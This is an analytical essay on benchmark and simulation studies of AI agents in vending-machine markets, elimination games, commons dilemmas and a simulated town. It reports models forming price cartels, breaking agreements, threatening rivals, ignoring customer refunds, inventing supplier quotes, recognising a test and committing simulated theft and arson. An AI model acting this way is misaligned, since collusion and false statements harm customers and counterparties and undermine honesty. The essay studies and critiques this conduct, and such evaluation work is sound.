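Such agreements break easily because a small price cut can bring a large immediate gain. Suppose tourists buy 30 bottles a day and all choose the cheapest machine, or divide equally if prices are the same. With all three machines at $2.15, each seller sells ten bottles and earns $6.50. A seller who cuts the price to $2.14 sells all 30 and earns $19.20 that day, while the others earn nothing. If they match the price the next day, everyone earns $6.40 a day from then on. The cheat gains $12.70 on the first day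 and then loses ten cents a day, so the losses take 127 days to cancel the gain. If only the ranking counts, the cut remains worthwhile because the cheat stays $19.20 ahead. The main danger for the cheat is that a rival responds with $2.13 and the price falls towards the $1.50 cost of a bottle.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena runs. It once identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. It also started a wholesale business without being asked. It gave competitors discounts only if they kept to retail prices favourable to Opus, and threatened a price war if they refused. It ended one agreement with Kimi K3 but did not tell Kimi for a week, according to TechFeed, and during that week both of Kimi's rivals undercut it.

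Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These counts are hard to compare without knowing how many agreements each model made, since an agent that proposes many has more to break. The counts also combine harms to different people. Breaking a promise to a rival is dishonest, but customers benefit if the promise was to keep prices high. A study should therefore record separately how agents treat customers, suppliers and competitors.

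Opus 4.6 promised customers refunds and did not pay them. Opus 5 made no such false promises but left the complaints unanswered, reasoning in one run that there was no clear penalty for doing so. The customers were no better off, but a study that counted only lies would show an improvement. This may be one reason why Anthropic, which makes Claude, could report in the same month that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

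Lies are hard to define because models often misremember prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. This is a good way to separate lies from memory errors, but it probably misses some lies, because a model can invent a number without saying so in its reasoning.

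Several cases in September met this standard. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another run, it claimed to be paying $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35. It had asked for the $1.00 price but not received it. Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler to match a price of $2.45, then told another supplier that the wholesaler charged $2.45, when it actually charged $2.55. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had never paid for.

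None of the three colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, so the tendency to form cartels can disappear from one version of a model to the next while false quotes continue. The tendency has also increased between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer cartels than with earlier Claude models and none of their deceptive tactics. Less than two weeks later, the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5, another Claude model, was the only one to start price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A finding about "Claude" or "GPT" in general can therefore be out of date within weeks.

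### Whether misconduct paid

The near-tie in July looks like a natural test of whether misconduct was necessary. GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds over six runs and finished slightly ahead of Opus 5, which paid $8.54. The difference is about $108 per run, or 1.5% of a $7,000 balance. Opus 5 therefore saved very little by treating its customers badly, and ignoring refunds could hardly have decided the contest.

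The result doesn't show that an honest agent would have won, because both agents misbehaved, one more than the other. Sol had proposed the first cartel and cheated on it immediately. The models also differ in many ways besides honesty. Opus 5 earned more when it ran alone, which may be partly due to invented quotes, better planning or both.

We would learn more from runs of the same model, against the same rivals, with and without the misconduct. To prevent it, one version could tell the agent not to lie or fix prices, and another could remove the opportunity, for instance by having the simulator pay valid refunds automatically and letting suppliers verify quotes. The difference in the final balance would estimate what misconduct was worth in that world. Both versions would be useful because instructions alone might also change other behaviour, such as how hard the agent bargains.

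The evidence that honest play can win is stronger for the single-player version than for the Arena. In the single-player version, GPT-6 Astra has the highest average balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), GPT-5.5 won an Arena round in April with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. But the outlet's source is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was praising his own company's model, though he cited Andon Labs' results.

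Some lies clearly got agents lower prices. One supplier matched the false soda price that Opus 5.5 quoted, and another gave Opus 4.6 a 40% reduction after it claimed to be a loyal customer that bought from nobody else. Misconduct isn't necessary for a high balance, but a simulated world rewards it if suppliers believe every quote.

Opus 5.5 gave up cartels and earned less than Opus 5, but this doesn't show that good conduct costs money. Its single-player balance was also lower, and giving up cartels can't explain that, because an agent with no rivals has nobody to form a cartel with.

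An agent can also do badly by being too suspicious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes a single-player test of Claude Fable 5.2, which recognised the benchmark and recalled from the benchmark's paper how the program calculates demand. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th. Its suspicions were partly right, because the simulator does include dishonest suppliers. But its strategy was poor, because a good shopkeeper would plan for dishonest suppliers and still order in bulk.

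### Agent Island

Vending machines reward good purchasing as well as good dealing with rivals. Connacher Murphy's *Agent Island* removes the business and leaves only persuasion. Its rules resemble those of the television show *Survivor*. Seven models, chosen at random and given anonymous labels, play five elimination rounds, each with four steps:

1. Each player, in random order, picks another for a private conversation.
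2. Each player makes a speech to the whole group about why it should stay.
3. Each player votes in secret to eliminate someone. The player with the most votes is out, and ties are broken at random.
4. All players, including those already out, update their notes on the game.

After five rounds, two players are left. They make final speeches, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. An agent that betrays everyone on its way to the final then needs its victims' votes, so breaking promises can be bad strategy as well as bad conduct.

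One of the published games shows how alliances form. Two players, PXBB and XTFR, had agreed on a standard for deciding whom to eliminate. In the third round, a player called QSZX objected that the two were using almost the same words and accused them of disguising coordination as principle. PXBB, XTFR and a third player then voted QSZX out, giving the accusation as their main reason. PXBB and XTFR both reached the final, which PXBB won.

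QSZX's accusation had a real basis, since PXBB had openly mentioned aligning with XTFR, but accusing a group that held three of the five votes was a strategic mistake. It is harder to say whether the group behaved badly, because the game is about making pacts. PXBB's claim that its pacts were "guardrails" and not a voting bloc is closer to deception, but a speech alone isn't enough to tell.

### Reading a Plackett–Luce ranking

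Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and ranked them with a *Plackett–Luce model*, a standard way to estimate skill from contests with more than two players. It works like a lottery. Each player i has a positive number λᵢ, its skill, which is its number of tickets. The chance that i wins is its share of all the tickets in the game:

P(i wins) = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₇)

The full statistical model then removes the winner's tickets and draws again for second place, and so on. *Agent Island* uses only the first draw, because only the winner gets anything. The software starts by assuming that every skill averages 1, then adjusts the estimates to fit the results. A win against strong opponents raises a model's estimated skill more than a win against weak ones.

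GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64, and GPT-5.2 came second with 3.10. If only these two competed, GPT-5.5 would win with a probability of 5.64/(5.64 + 3.10) = 0.645, or a little less than two times in three. The paper gives 0.644 because it averages over the uncertainty in both skills.

*Agent Island* reports skills as ticket counts, so the probability depends only on their ratio. In many rating systems, including the one for chess, it depends on the difference between two ratings. Putting the difference of 2.54 into the usual formula for those systems, 1/(1 + e^(−2.54)), would mistakenly give a much larger number, 93%. Doubling both skills would raise that figure to more than 99%, although it wouldn't change the probability in the lottery.

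The certainty that an advantage exists is also different from its size, though readers can confuse the two. Given the data, the probability that GPT-5.5 is more skilled than GPT-5.2 is 99.8%, but GPT-5.5 should still lose more than a third of their contests. If five players of skill 1 join them, the seven players hold 13.74 tickets in total, and GPT-5.5 should win 41% of games, GPT-5.2 23%, and the other five 36% combined. In the real games, GPT-5.5 won 68 of 152, or 45%.

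The lower ranks warrant more caution. One model lost the only game it played, yet it ranks 20th of 49, above models that have played, and sometimes won, hundreds of games. Its estimate of 0.89 is little more than the starting assumption, and the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 3.35.

### How alliances break the ranking

The lottery assumes that each model has one fixed skill, and that the ratio between two players' chances stays the same whoever else is playing. In the example above, GPT-5.5 has 1.8 times the chance of GPT-5.2, and the lottery requires the same ratio with any other five opponents. This is reasonable for sprinters in separate lanes, but doubtful when players determine each other's results, as PXBB's win shows. If a stranger had played in XTFR's place, PXBB might have been the one to leave in the third round, but the ranking credits the win to PXBB alone.

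Murphy found systematic evidence of this problem in the final votes. When the two finalists came from different developers, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely than other jurors to vote for a finalist from their own developer (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI, 10.4 for Google, 7.5 for xAI and 3.7 for Anthropic. Only OpenAI's effect is clearly different from zero. The evidence for an effect at Google and xAI is only slightly stronger than at Anthropic, although Murphy contrasts Anthropic with the other three.

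The players were anonymous, so jurors could not look up which developer had built a finalist. Perhaps models from the same developer reason and write in similar ways and so find each other's speeches convincing. Such a shared taste would not be misconduct, but it can distort the ranking as much as collusion would.

Suppose two finalists are equally good and each of the five jurors is equally likely to choose either. Each finalist then wins half the time. Now suppose two of the jurors come from the first finalist's developer, which raises their chance of voting for it by OpenAI's 15.7 points, to 65.7%. If the jurors vote independently, the first finalist wins about 62% of the time. This advantage is nearly as large as the top-ranked model's over the second, and the lottery would count it as skill. A developer with many models in the pool benefits most, and OpenAI had 11 of the 49.

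A researcher could check how much this matters by removing the votes of same-developer jurors and recomputing the winners, or by playing games with only one model from each developer. Using the full order of elimination would give more information per game, as Murphy points out, but the results would depend more on the fixed-skill assumption. Players may vote out a strong opponent early because it is strong, and the lottery would then count its early exit as weakness.

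Murphy also warns that models get no reward for winning and might act differently if something depended on the result. The ranking is still a useful record of which models won against these opponents, but it is a weaker guide to how a model would do in a new group, especially one full of related models.

### Building and rivalry in Civilization VI

Strategy games test whether an agent notices what a rival is building while it builds something itself, which neither of these worlds tests well. In *Civilization VI*, each player develops an empire over hundreds of turns and can win in six ways: science, culture, domination, religion, diplomacy and score. An agent has to choose its own route to victory and keep the other players from completing theirs.

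*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, a post by a developer who works with governments at the Tony Blair Institute, describes how the developer found a debugging connection in a game and turned it into 76 tools that let a language model play. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, helped write the tools and tested them by playing.

By the middle of one game, the agent was leading, with the largest trade network, alliances on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. French culture had been spreading to every city on the map for about a hundred turns, but the agent didn't notice until there was no peaceful way to stop it. The tools it tried to use in response failed. On turn 305 of 330, it destroyed the French city of Toulouse with two nuclear devices, but France still won, by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

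The agent's view of the game explains part of this. A human player sees the map, the units and the notifications all at once. The agent sees nothing until it calls a tool, and the general overview returns only four lines of text. It learns about French culture only if it asks, and it has little reason to ask while its own plan is going well. Its choice of a diplomatic victory made sense at the time, but it did not regularly check, every ten turns or so, whether another player was closer to winning in some other way.

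The scaffold may be responsible for some of the failure. To test this, the developer could add a line to the overview that shows each rival's progress towards all six victories, and replay the game. If the agent then reacts in time, the problem was that the scaffold hadn't shown it the threat. If it sees the numbers and carries on with its trade routes, the weakness is in its planning. The broken tools also need to be fixed and the game replayed, since even a perfect plan fails if the program doesn't carry out the orders.

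The nuclear strike is poor evidence of bad conduct, because nuclear weapons are an ordinary part of the game and a human player about to lose on turn 305 might well have used them. The agent made its more serious mistake about a hundred turns earlier, when it didn't check France's culture while it could still have competed.

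## Running worlds with shared resources

Agents that share a resource can all lose if together they take too much of it, unlike in *Civilization VI*, where an agent loses when a rival wins. To measure the agents' restraint, a researcher has to calculate how much they can take without depleting the resource and compare that with how much they do take.

### A month in GovSim

GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, does this with a lake. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse*. One language model plays five fishermen, and the lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

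1. Each agent privately chooses how many tons to catch.
2. The program carries out all the catches at once and announces them.
3. The agents talk freely and can agree on limits.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.

The run ends after 12 months, or earlier if fewer than 5 tons remain. The arithmetic is that of the algae tank described earlier. The most that the group can safely take in month t is

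f(t) = max{x : g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)}

Here h(t) is the stock at the start of the month, x is the total catch and g is the growth factor, which is 2. A full lake can sustain a catch of 50 tons, or 10 per agent, while a lake with 60 tons can sustain only 30, or 6 per agent.

The main measure is the *survival rate*, the share of runs that last all 12 months. GovSim also reports efficiency (the total catch as a share of the 600 tons that a well-managed lake would yield) and equality (one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality). The three measures need to be read together. If five agents split all the fish evenly in the first month, they get 20 tons each and the fish die out, but the run still scores 100% on equality and 16.7% on efficiency.

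Piatti and colleagues ran 15 models through three stories with the same arithmetic: the fishery, a pasture where shepherds graze sheep, and a river that factories pollute. GPT-4o had the best overall survival rate, 53.3%, or eight of its 15 runs. Most of the smaller models used up the stock in the first month. The first harvest comes before the first conversation, so those models never got to negotiate, and GovSim mostly measured their first guess at how much to take.

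The researchers then removed the conversations for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. Without conversations, the agents overused the resource by 22%. In the original runs, the agents had mostly used their conversations to agree on catches at or below the safe limit.

Another experiment added a reminder based on *universalization*, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. The reminder raised average survival time by four months. But in it, agents read that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, which the program had calculated for them. The gain could therefore have come from the moral idea, the number, or both.

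In another test, a newcomer who cared only about money joined four established GPT-4o agents after three months. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. All five fishery communities still survived, so every failure was in the pasture or on the river. In one successful run, the newcomer overharvested at first and cut back after the others objected.

### Newer models and harder versions

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Two studies from 2025 repeated the work and added newer models. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that DeepSeek-V3 kept fish in the lake for all 12 months and caught almost the maximum. GPT-4o-mini used up the fish in the first month, but got a perfect result when given the universalization reminder.

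Other runs mixed the two models. Groups with four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived in every run. Groups with three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents survived in one run out of three, and those with a GPT-4o-mini majority collapsed almost at once.

In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent had caught 20 tons, and a DeepSeek agent proposed a limit of 10 tons each. That limit is sustainable when the lake is full but too high after overfishing. If the other four agents had caught 10 tons each, 40 tons would have remained and doubled to 80, enough to sustain a catch of only 8 tons per agent. At 10 tons each, the lake would shrink to 60 tons, then to 20, and run out in the fourth month. Curvo and colleagues report that the stronger agents lowered their catches when they had to. Yet groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months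 on average, although GPT-4-turbo had a perfect record in the fishery without other models.

The other replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025), compared models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1, with general models of similar size. The reasoning models did better but needed more computing power. Older models also improved a lot when the prompt stated limits explicitly, while newer ones handled implied limits better.

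The most demanding successor is *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026). Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish a round, and an agent that falls short and has no savings drops out for good. Agents can also propose laws, written as short Python programs, which the simulator tests on a copy of the world before the group votes. Laws that pass run automatically every round and can cap catches, move savings or expel a member.

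Restraint here means *intact survival*, in which the group completes 12 rounds and nobody starves. A group can expel a member and still meet this standard. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each. The lake had three settings. In the standard one, it could yield 50 units a round, and the group needed 35. In the second, its capacity shrank until supply over the whole run only just equalled need. In the third, it shrank until it yielded 28 units, enough for exactly four agents.

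| Setting | Intact survival without laws | Intact survival with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ample fish | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough, if agents save early | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too few fish for five agents | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is uncertain, because its p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.211 after correction for Rehm's six comparisons. The 52.5% isn't comparable to GPT-4o's 53.3% from 2024, because GovSim agents could not starve and the 2024 figure averages three stories. In Rehm's standard fishery without laws, at least one agent was still active after 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs. That is far better than most models did in 2024, though the stated need for 7 units may help by suggesting a catch below the safe 10.

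In the third setting, Rehm tried two remedies that each raised intact survival to 27.5%, or 11 of 40 runs. One let the models reason at length before acting, and all 11 successful groups expelled members. The other gave the group a treasury of 100 units, enough to feed the fifth agent for 14 rounds, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members with this support. Averaging the results of the two remedies would hide this difference in how the groups survived.

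### The Energy Society

In the fishery, agents pay for greed. In the Energy Society, the world built by Hansen and colleagues, they pay for thinking. An agent's energy cost for each call to its model is

C = 0.015 × T × √S

T is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model generates, and S is its size in billions of parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model uses 30 units per thousand tokens, and a 9-billion-parameter model uses 45. The five models are Gemma4-E4B, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

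A run lasts 30 days. Every day the program offers 12 exam questions as jobs, worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty, and wrong answers earn nothing. After the discussion, each agent attempts a job, donates energy or idles for 10 units. Only a donation can revive an agent that has run out of energy.

| Model | Days active, selfish goal | Days active, collective goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 |
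| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 |

The collective goal mostly moved active days from small models to large ones through donations, and total active days rose only from 109 to 112 out of a possible 150. Size alone doesn't explain why the large models failed. When Hansen and colleagues removed the surcharge for size, Qwen3.5-9B still used 153 units a day (about 10,200 tokens), while Gemma used 66 (about 4,400 tokens).

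The researchers expected that halving the number of jobs would hurt everyone, but the three small models stayed active throughout under the selfish goal. Hansen and colleagues suggest that having fewer options made decisions easier. Another, simpler reason is that six jobs are still enough for five agents, so a test of real scarcity would offer three or four. Removing the agents' memory had a clearer effect. Without a record of their failures, agents with the selfish goal took more risks, and the share of hard jobs they attempted rose from 38% to 57%.

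In the Energy Society, unlike in a fishery, each agent owns its energy, and new jobs arrive every day however many the agents took the day before. Nobody can ruin the supply by overusing it, so the survival figures measure thrift and generosity more than restraint. Hansen and colleagues warn about the small number of runs and say that different wording could shift the results. Models produced about three invalid responses per run, which the program replaced with fallback behaviour.

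### Port of Mars and human behaviour

Port of Mars, in which players divide ten coins a round between the port's health and their own points, can be compared with real people because people have played it. Slumbers and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model playing all five roles shows *algorithmic fidelity*, which means that its responses match the patterns in comparable human groups. The idea comes from survey research and has four conditions:

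- People can't tell the model's text from human text.
- People can infer the described personality from the model's responses.
- The model's behaviour follows naturally from the personality in the prompt (*forward continuity*).
- Relationships between personality and behaviour match those in human data (*pattern correspondence*).

They tested only the last two. The first needs transcripts of people playing, which they did not have, and the second needs many human judges.

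To test forward continuity, they described some players as selfish or Machiavellian and others as generous or selfless. The selfish players spent 8.3 coins on port health, while the cooperative ones spent 40.8. The selfish players also took 25% of the *dirty cards* on offer, which earn points but harm the port, compared with 11% for the cooperative players. This is an easy test, since the model mostly had to act as it was described.

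Pattern correspondence is a harder test. The original human study used a questionnaire to sort players into four cultural types, and Slumbers and colleagues gave the model a description of each type. The table shows how often each type took a dirty card when it could.

| Cultural type | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 14.3% | 15% |
| Egalitarian individualist | 14% | 13% |
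| Hierarchical communitarian | 11.5% | 7% |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 8% | 4% |

The order matched exactly, though with four types there is a 1 in 24 chance of that happening at random. Points matched only for the two individualist types. Health spending didn't match at all. The human types all spent about the same, from 47.5 to 52.5 coins, while the model's individualists spent 13 to 17 and its communitarians 32 to 34. The model seems to have exaggerated the traits in the descriptions. These results give little support for using such agents in place of people.

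Slumbers and colleagues then described players by *social value orientation*, an angle that shows how much a player values other players' rewards compared with its own. At 0° a player cares only about itself, at 45° it cares equally about both, and below 0° it wants others to do badly. In groups of five players with angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°, the −15° player paid about 3 coins a round for health and averaged 10 points, while the 60° player paid 7 coins and averaged 4 points. The port survived in 81% of games, and in 71% when the planning meetings were removed. Even with 100 games in each condition, that gap would be only 1.7 standard errors. The drop in health spending without meetings is firmer evidence, because it was statistically significant for three of the five players.

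Groups with no leader survived in 81% of games. Survival averaged about 83% when everyone knew who the leader was and 67% when only the leader, or only the others, knew. Slumbers and colleagues credit the higher survival to the presence of a recognised leader. But 83% is close to the no-leader figure, so a leader everyone knows about may change little, while a leader known to only part of the group may do harm.

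### Overuse, weak punishment and empty talk

These worlds produce different failures, some of which come from the scaffold or the rules. Overuse is the clearest failure because GovSim compares every catch with a calculated limit. Early collapses usually came from a bad first choice, while later ones usually happened because agents failed to adjust as the stock shrank.

Evidence on punishment is weaker. Only 1% of what GovSim agents said fell into a category that combines punishment with making excuses, and an agent that had overfished usually avoided the subject. But GovSim has no fines or bans, so an agent could punish only with words or by overfishing in return. The low figure therefore can't show that the agents were unwilling to punish.

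Rehm's agents could expel an agent, although the purpose was to save food rather than to punish. They often proposed expulsion but rarely approved it. Of the expulsion laws whose trial run showed who would be expelled, 1.6% passed. In a controlled test with one fixed law, 8% of votes were in favour when the preview showed which agent would be expelled, and 55% when the removal would happen in a later round. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap. Rehm concludes that the vote is the bottleneck. It can't be the only one, because when a single agent could enact laws without a vote, every expulsion law passed and intact survival still reached only 15%.

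The best examples of talk without action come from Port of Mars. As leader, the −15° player told the others to put the port's survival before personal goals, then privately planned to contribute as little as possible. Slumbers and colleagues call this cheap talk. But a single call to the model writes everyone's lines in the meeting, so no agent made a promise and then broke it. The prompt for the plan also includes sample answers, and the private plan in one of the two published examples repeats a sample almost word for word, including the phrase about contributing "minimally". Researchers who want to study hypocrisy should have each agent write its own lines and remove the samples from the prompt.

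### Reasoning ahead or recognising the story

Agents that preserve a stock may have worked out the consequences of overuse, or they may have recognised a familiar dilemma and given the familiar answer. Slumbers and colleagues chose an obscure game, Port of Mars, to avoid the second possibility, but this only partly solves the problem. Although the model is unlikely to have learned the best way to play, the prompt states that the team must keep the port alive or everyone dies, which is easy to recognise as a lesson about cooperation.

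Piatti and colleagues favour the first explanation. They gave each model 150 problems on each of four skills, such as choosing a safe catch or estimating the limit from beliefs about what others will do. Scores on the safe-catch problems explained 92% of the variation in survival time between models. But stronger models tend to be better at most things, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) also cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

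Changing the story while keeping the arithmetic is a better test. These are the survival rates of the three best models in GovSim:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% |

If the models needed only arithmetic, the columns should be similar. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it has one variable, fish, while the pasture has both sheep and grass, but this doesn't explain why Claude 3 Opus did best on the pasture. Recognizing a familiar problem doesn't explain the results either, because the pasture is the classic textbook case, from Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons, and both GPT models did badly there. With only five runs per cell, small differences mean little, but a difference between 100% and 0% is hard to attribute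 to luck.

Curvo and colleagues went further and replaced the fish with rubbish that five housemates have to clear. Eight models that failed every fishery run also played this version, and five of them survived every run of it. Curvo and colleagues suggest that models treat losses differently from gains, and note that the housemates sometimes discussed a rota, which the fishermen never did. Models may have learned to share chores from human writing. A tendency to name large amounts could also explain the results, since it would empty the lake but clean the house.

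With the universalization reminder, however, which puts the safe amount in the prompt, GPT-4o survived every run of all three original stories, so it probably struggled with the pasture and the river because it had trouble working out the limit. Llama-3-70B survived every fishery and pollution run with the reminder but still emptied the pasture in the first month, so being given the safe amount was not enough for every model.

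To separate the two explanations, a researcher can keep the familiar fishery and change the numbers. If the fish stock grows by half each month instead of doubling, a full lake can sustain a catch of only 33 tons, or about 6 per agent. Agents who repeat the usual answer of 10 tons each leave 50 tons, which grow to 75. Their next catch leaves 25, which grow to 37.5, and the lake runs out in the third month. Agents who work out the new limit will survive. Removing other help makes the test stricter. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version of GovSim without conversations or the reminder, in which agents see only the stock and everyone's past catches.

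Rehm's second setting comes close to such a test, because agents have to save in the early months for a later shortage. Only 5% of groups got through without anyone starving. That suggests limited foresight, but the setting has no slack, so a group could plan well and still fail after one careless catch. A version with a small surplus would show whether groups fail because agents can't foresee the shortage or only because the setting leaves no room for mistakes.

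## Running a society of agents for weeks

A run of the fishery ends after 12 rounds, but in a world that runs for weeks, one agent can take thousands of actions. That history is too long to fit in the agent's prompt, so the scaffold replaces most of it with summaries. The agent usually writes these summaries itself, and it treats any mistakes in them as fact when it plans what to do next.

Suppose a fact has a 95% chance of surviving intact each time an agent rewrites a summary. If the agent rewrites the previous day's summary every day, the fact has a 46% chance of surviving 15 days. If the agent instead returns to the original log and condenses it only twice, the chance is 90%. The method of compression can therefore matter as much as the model's skill at summarising.

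A mistake can also spread to other agents. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town whose agents proposed a new member called Lux. The town's records listed the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents spent several days preparing for the arrival, passed a welcome protocol and published a letter to Lux. When the researchers searched the logs for misinformation, they counted one claim about Lux as a case of inventing a nonexistent agent, although the town's records may have misled the agent that made the claim.

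Long runs also give agents time to form norms, or shared expectations about acceptable behaviour, and to abandon those norms when they see others break them without being punished.

### The town and its rules

Emergence World is a simulated town with more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Its clock and weather follow New York's, and the agents can read live news and search the internet. The main study in Emergence World ran for 15 days, while Smallville's runs covered at most seven simulated days and Project Sid's lasted four hours.

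Each world starts with ten agents who have names, personalities and roles, such as risk researcher or conflict mediator. They have more than 120 tools. About 30 are always available, but many of the others work only in certain places. For example, an agent has to walk to the town hall to vote. Each agent has three kinds of memory: a searchable, timestamped record of events, a diary that it writes and rereads, and a list of its relationships with the other agents.

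The agents have four needs, scored from 0 to 100: knowledge, self-care, influence and energy. Energy falls all the time, and an agent dies if its energy reaches zero. To recharge, the agent must go home and spend compute credits, the town's currency. Everyone starts with three credits. Agents earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, and the group votes on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits away or steal them.

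Any agent can propose a law, which passes if 70% of the agents, including the proposer, support it. A separate language model that serves as administrator then carries it out. Laws can amend the constitution, add tools, and create or remove agents.

Akkil and colleagues ran four worlds with one model each and a fifth with three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. They compared the worlds on eleven indicators: population, crime, voting, places visited, tools used, public writing, relationships, the economy, new constitutional articles, deception and similar offences, and new tools. The table gives six of their measures. Most of the crime totals come from *Emergence World*, a post by Emergence AI, the company that built the town.

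| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Crimes | 0 | 183 | 683 | 2 | 237 or 352 |
| Confirmed deceptions | 18 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| New constitutional articles | 32 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Blog and billboard posts | 249 | 18 | 281 | 12 | 360 |
| Tools used by at least three agents | 73% | 56% | 77% | 21% | 82% |

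The Grok agents were all dead within about four days and the GPT-5-mini agents within seven, so their totals cover much less time. Grok's 183 crimes in four days and Gemini's 683 in 15 both come to about 46 a day. Inequality is also hard to compare because the highest possible Gini coefficient depends on the number of survivors, and is 0.67 for three and 0.90 for ten. The Gini coefficient of credits was 0.59 in the mixed world and 0.48 in the Claude world.

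Agents die when they run out of energy or when the others vote to remove them. Theft can contribute, because a robbed agent may be unable to pay for recharging. But the Gemini agents committed far more crimes than the Grok agents and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed almost none and all died because they didn't take the actions they needed to survive. Violence therefore doesn't by itself explain why the Grok world collapsed.

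Akkil and colleagues give some of the worlds labels that don't fit their own definitions. They call the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction without governance", a category that requires an intact population. By their criteria it was a collapse, and so was the mixed world, which lost more than half of its agents. They also conclude that outcomes cluster around a few types, but they gave each of the five worlds a different label, so their results can't show clustering.

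The crime count for the mixed world is also uncertain, since the paper reports 237 offences and the company's post reports 352. A table in the paper lists 28 fires set by one agent, Flora, but the paper's narrative gives 56.

### Crimes as named tools

Agents in the town have separate tools for assault, theft and arson. The prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to restore influence, then adds that physical violence is criminal. It also explains how to steal credits, but describes theft as illegal and risky. According to its description, the arson tool is only for agents whose "character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads like an instruction for playing a role.

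Some roles encourage the same behavior. The conflict mediator is told to "manufacture productive conflict", and the suggested methods include physical confrontations. The intelligence specialist's instructions include taking what it can. All the agents are also told that the town rewards action and that empty talk uses up their energy.

Akkil and colleagues reply that the tools exist to create genuine moral dilemmas, and that they want to see whether agents use them. This is a good defence of comparing the models, since Claude's agents committed no crimes under the same instructions that led to 683 in the Gemini world. But the counts don't estimate how often these models would become violent without such instructions. Some of the difference may also reflect how willingly each model plays a role. Running another set of worlds with punching removed from the ways to gain influence would show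 how much that sentence in the instructions contributed.

The prompt also tells each agent which model it runs on. A model trained on text about its own reputation might act in line with that reputation, so a careful replication would withhold the model names or swap them between worlds.

### Agreement in the Claude world

Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. On the first day they passed twelve measures, including a tax on inaction and a rule that public claims must be testable. Emergence AI describes this as rubber-stamping with little meaningful dissent. Akkil and colleagues classify the approval rate the same way, but argue that the number of votes suggests active engagement.

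The voting rule explains part of the high approval rate. The proposer counts as one supporter, so a law passes automatically after six more votes. If every proposal had passed that way, the agents would have cast 348 votes, close to the actual 332. Up to three agents who disagreed could abstain without stopping a law or being counted in the approval rate. Only about seven votes in the whole run were against a proposal.

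Ten agents on the same model may also agree because they reason alike. Their votes would then be sincere but add little independent judgment. A researcher could test whether the agents are merely assenting by planting a harmful proposal, such as one that transfers everyone's credits to its author, and checking whether it passes as easily as the others.

A lower approval rate is not necessarily better. Akkil and colleagues call 55% to 85% healthy, and the Gemini agents' approval rate was in that range while they burned buildings.

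### Lies in a world without crime

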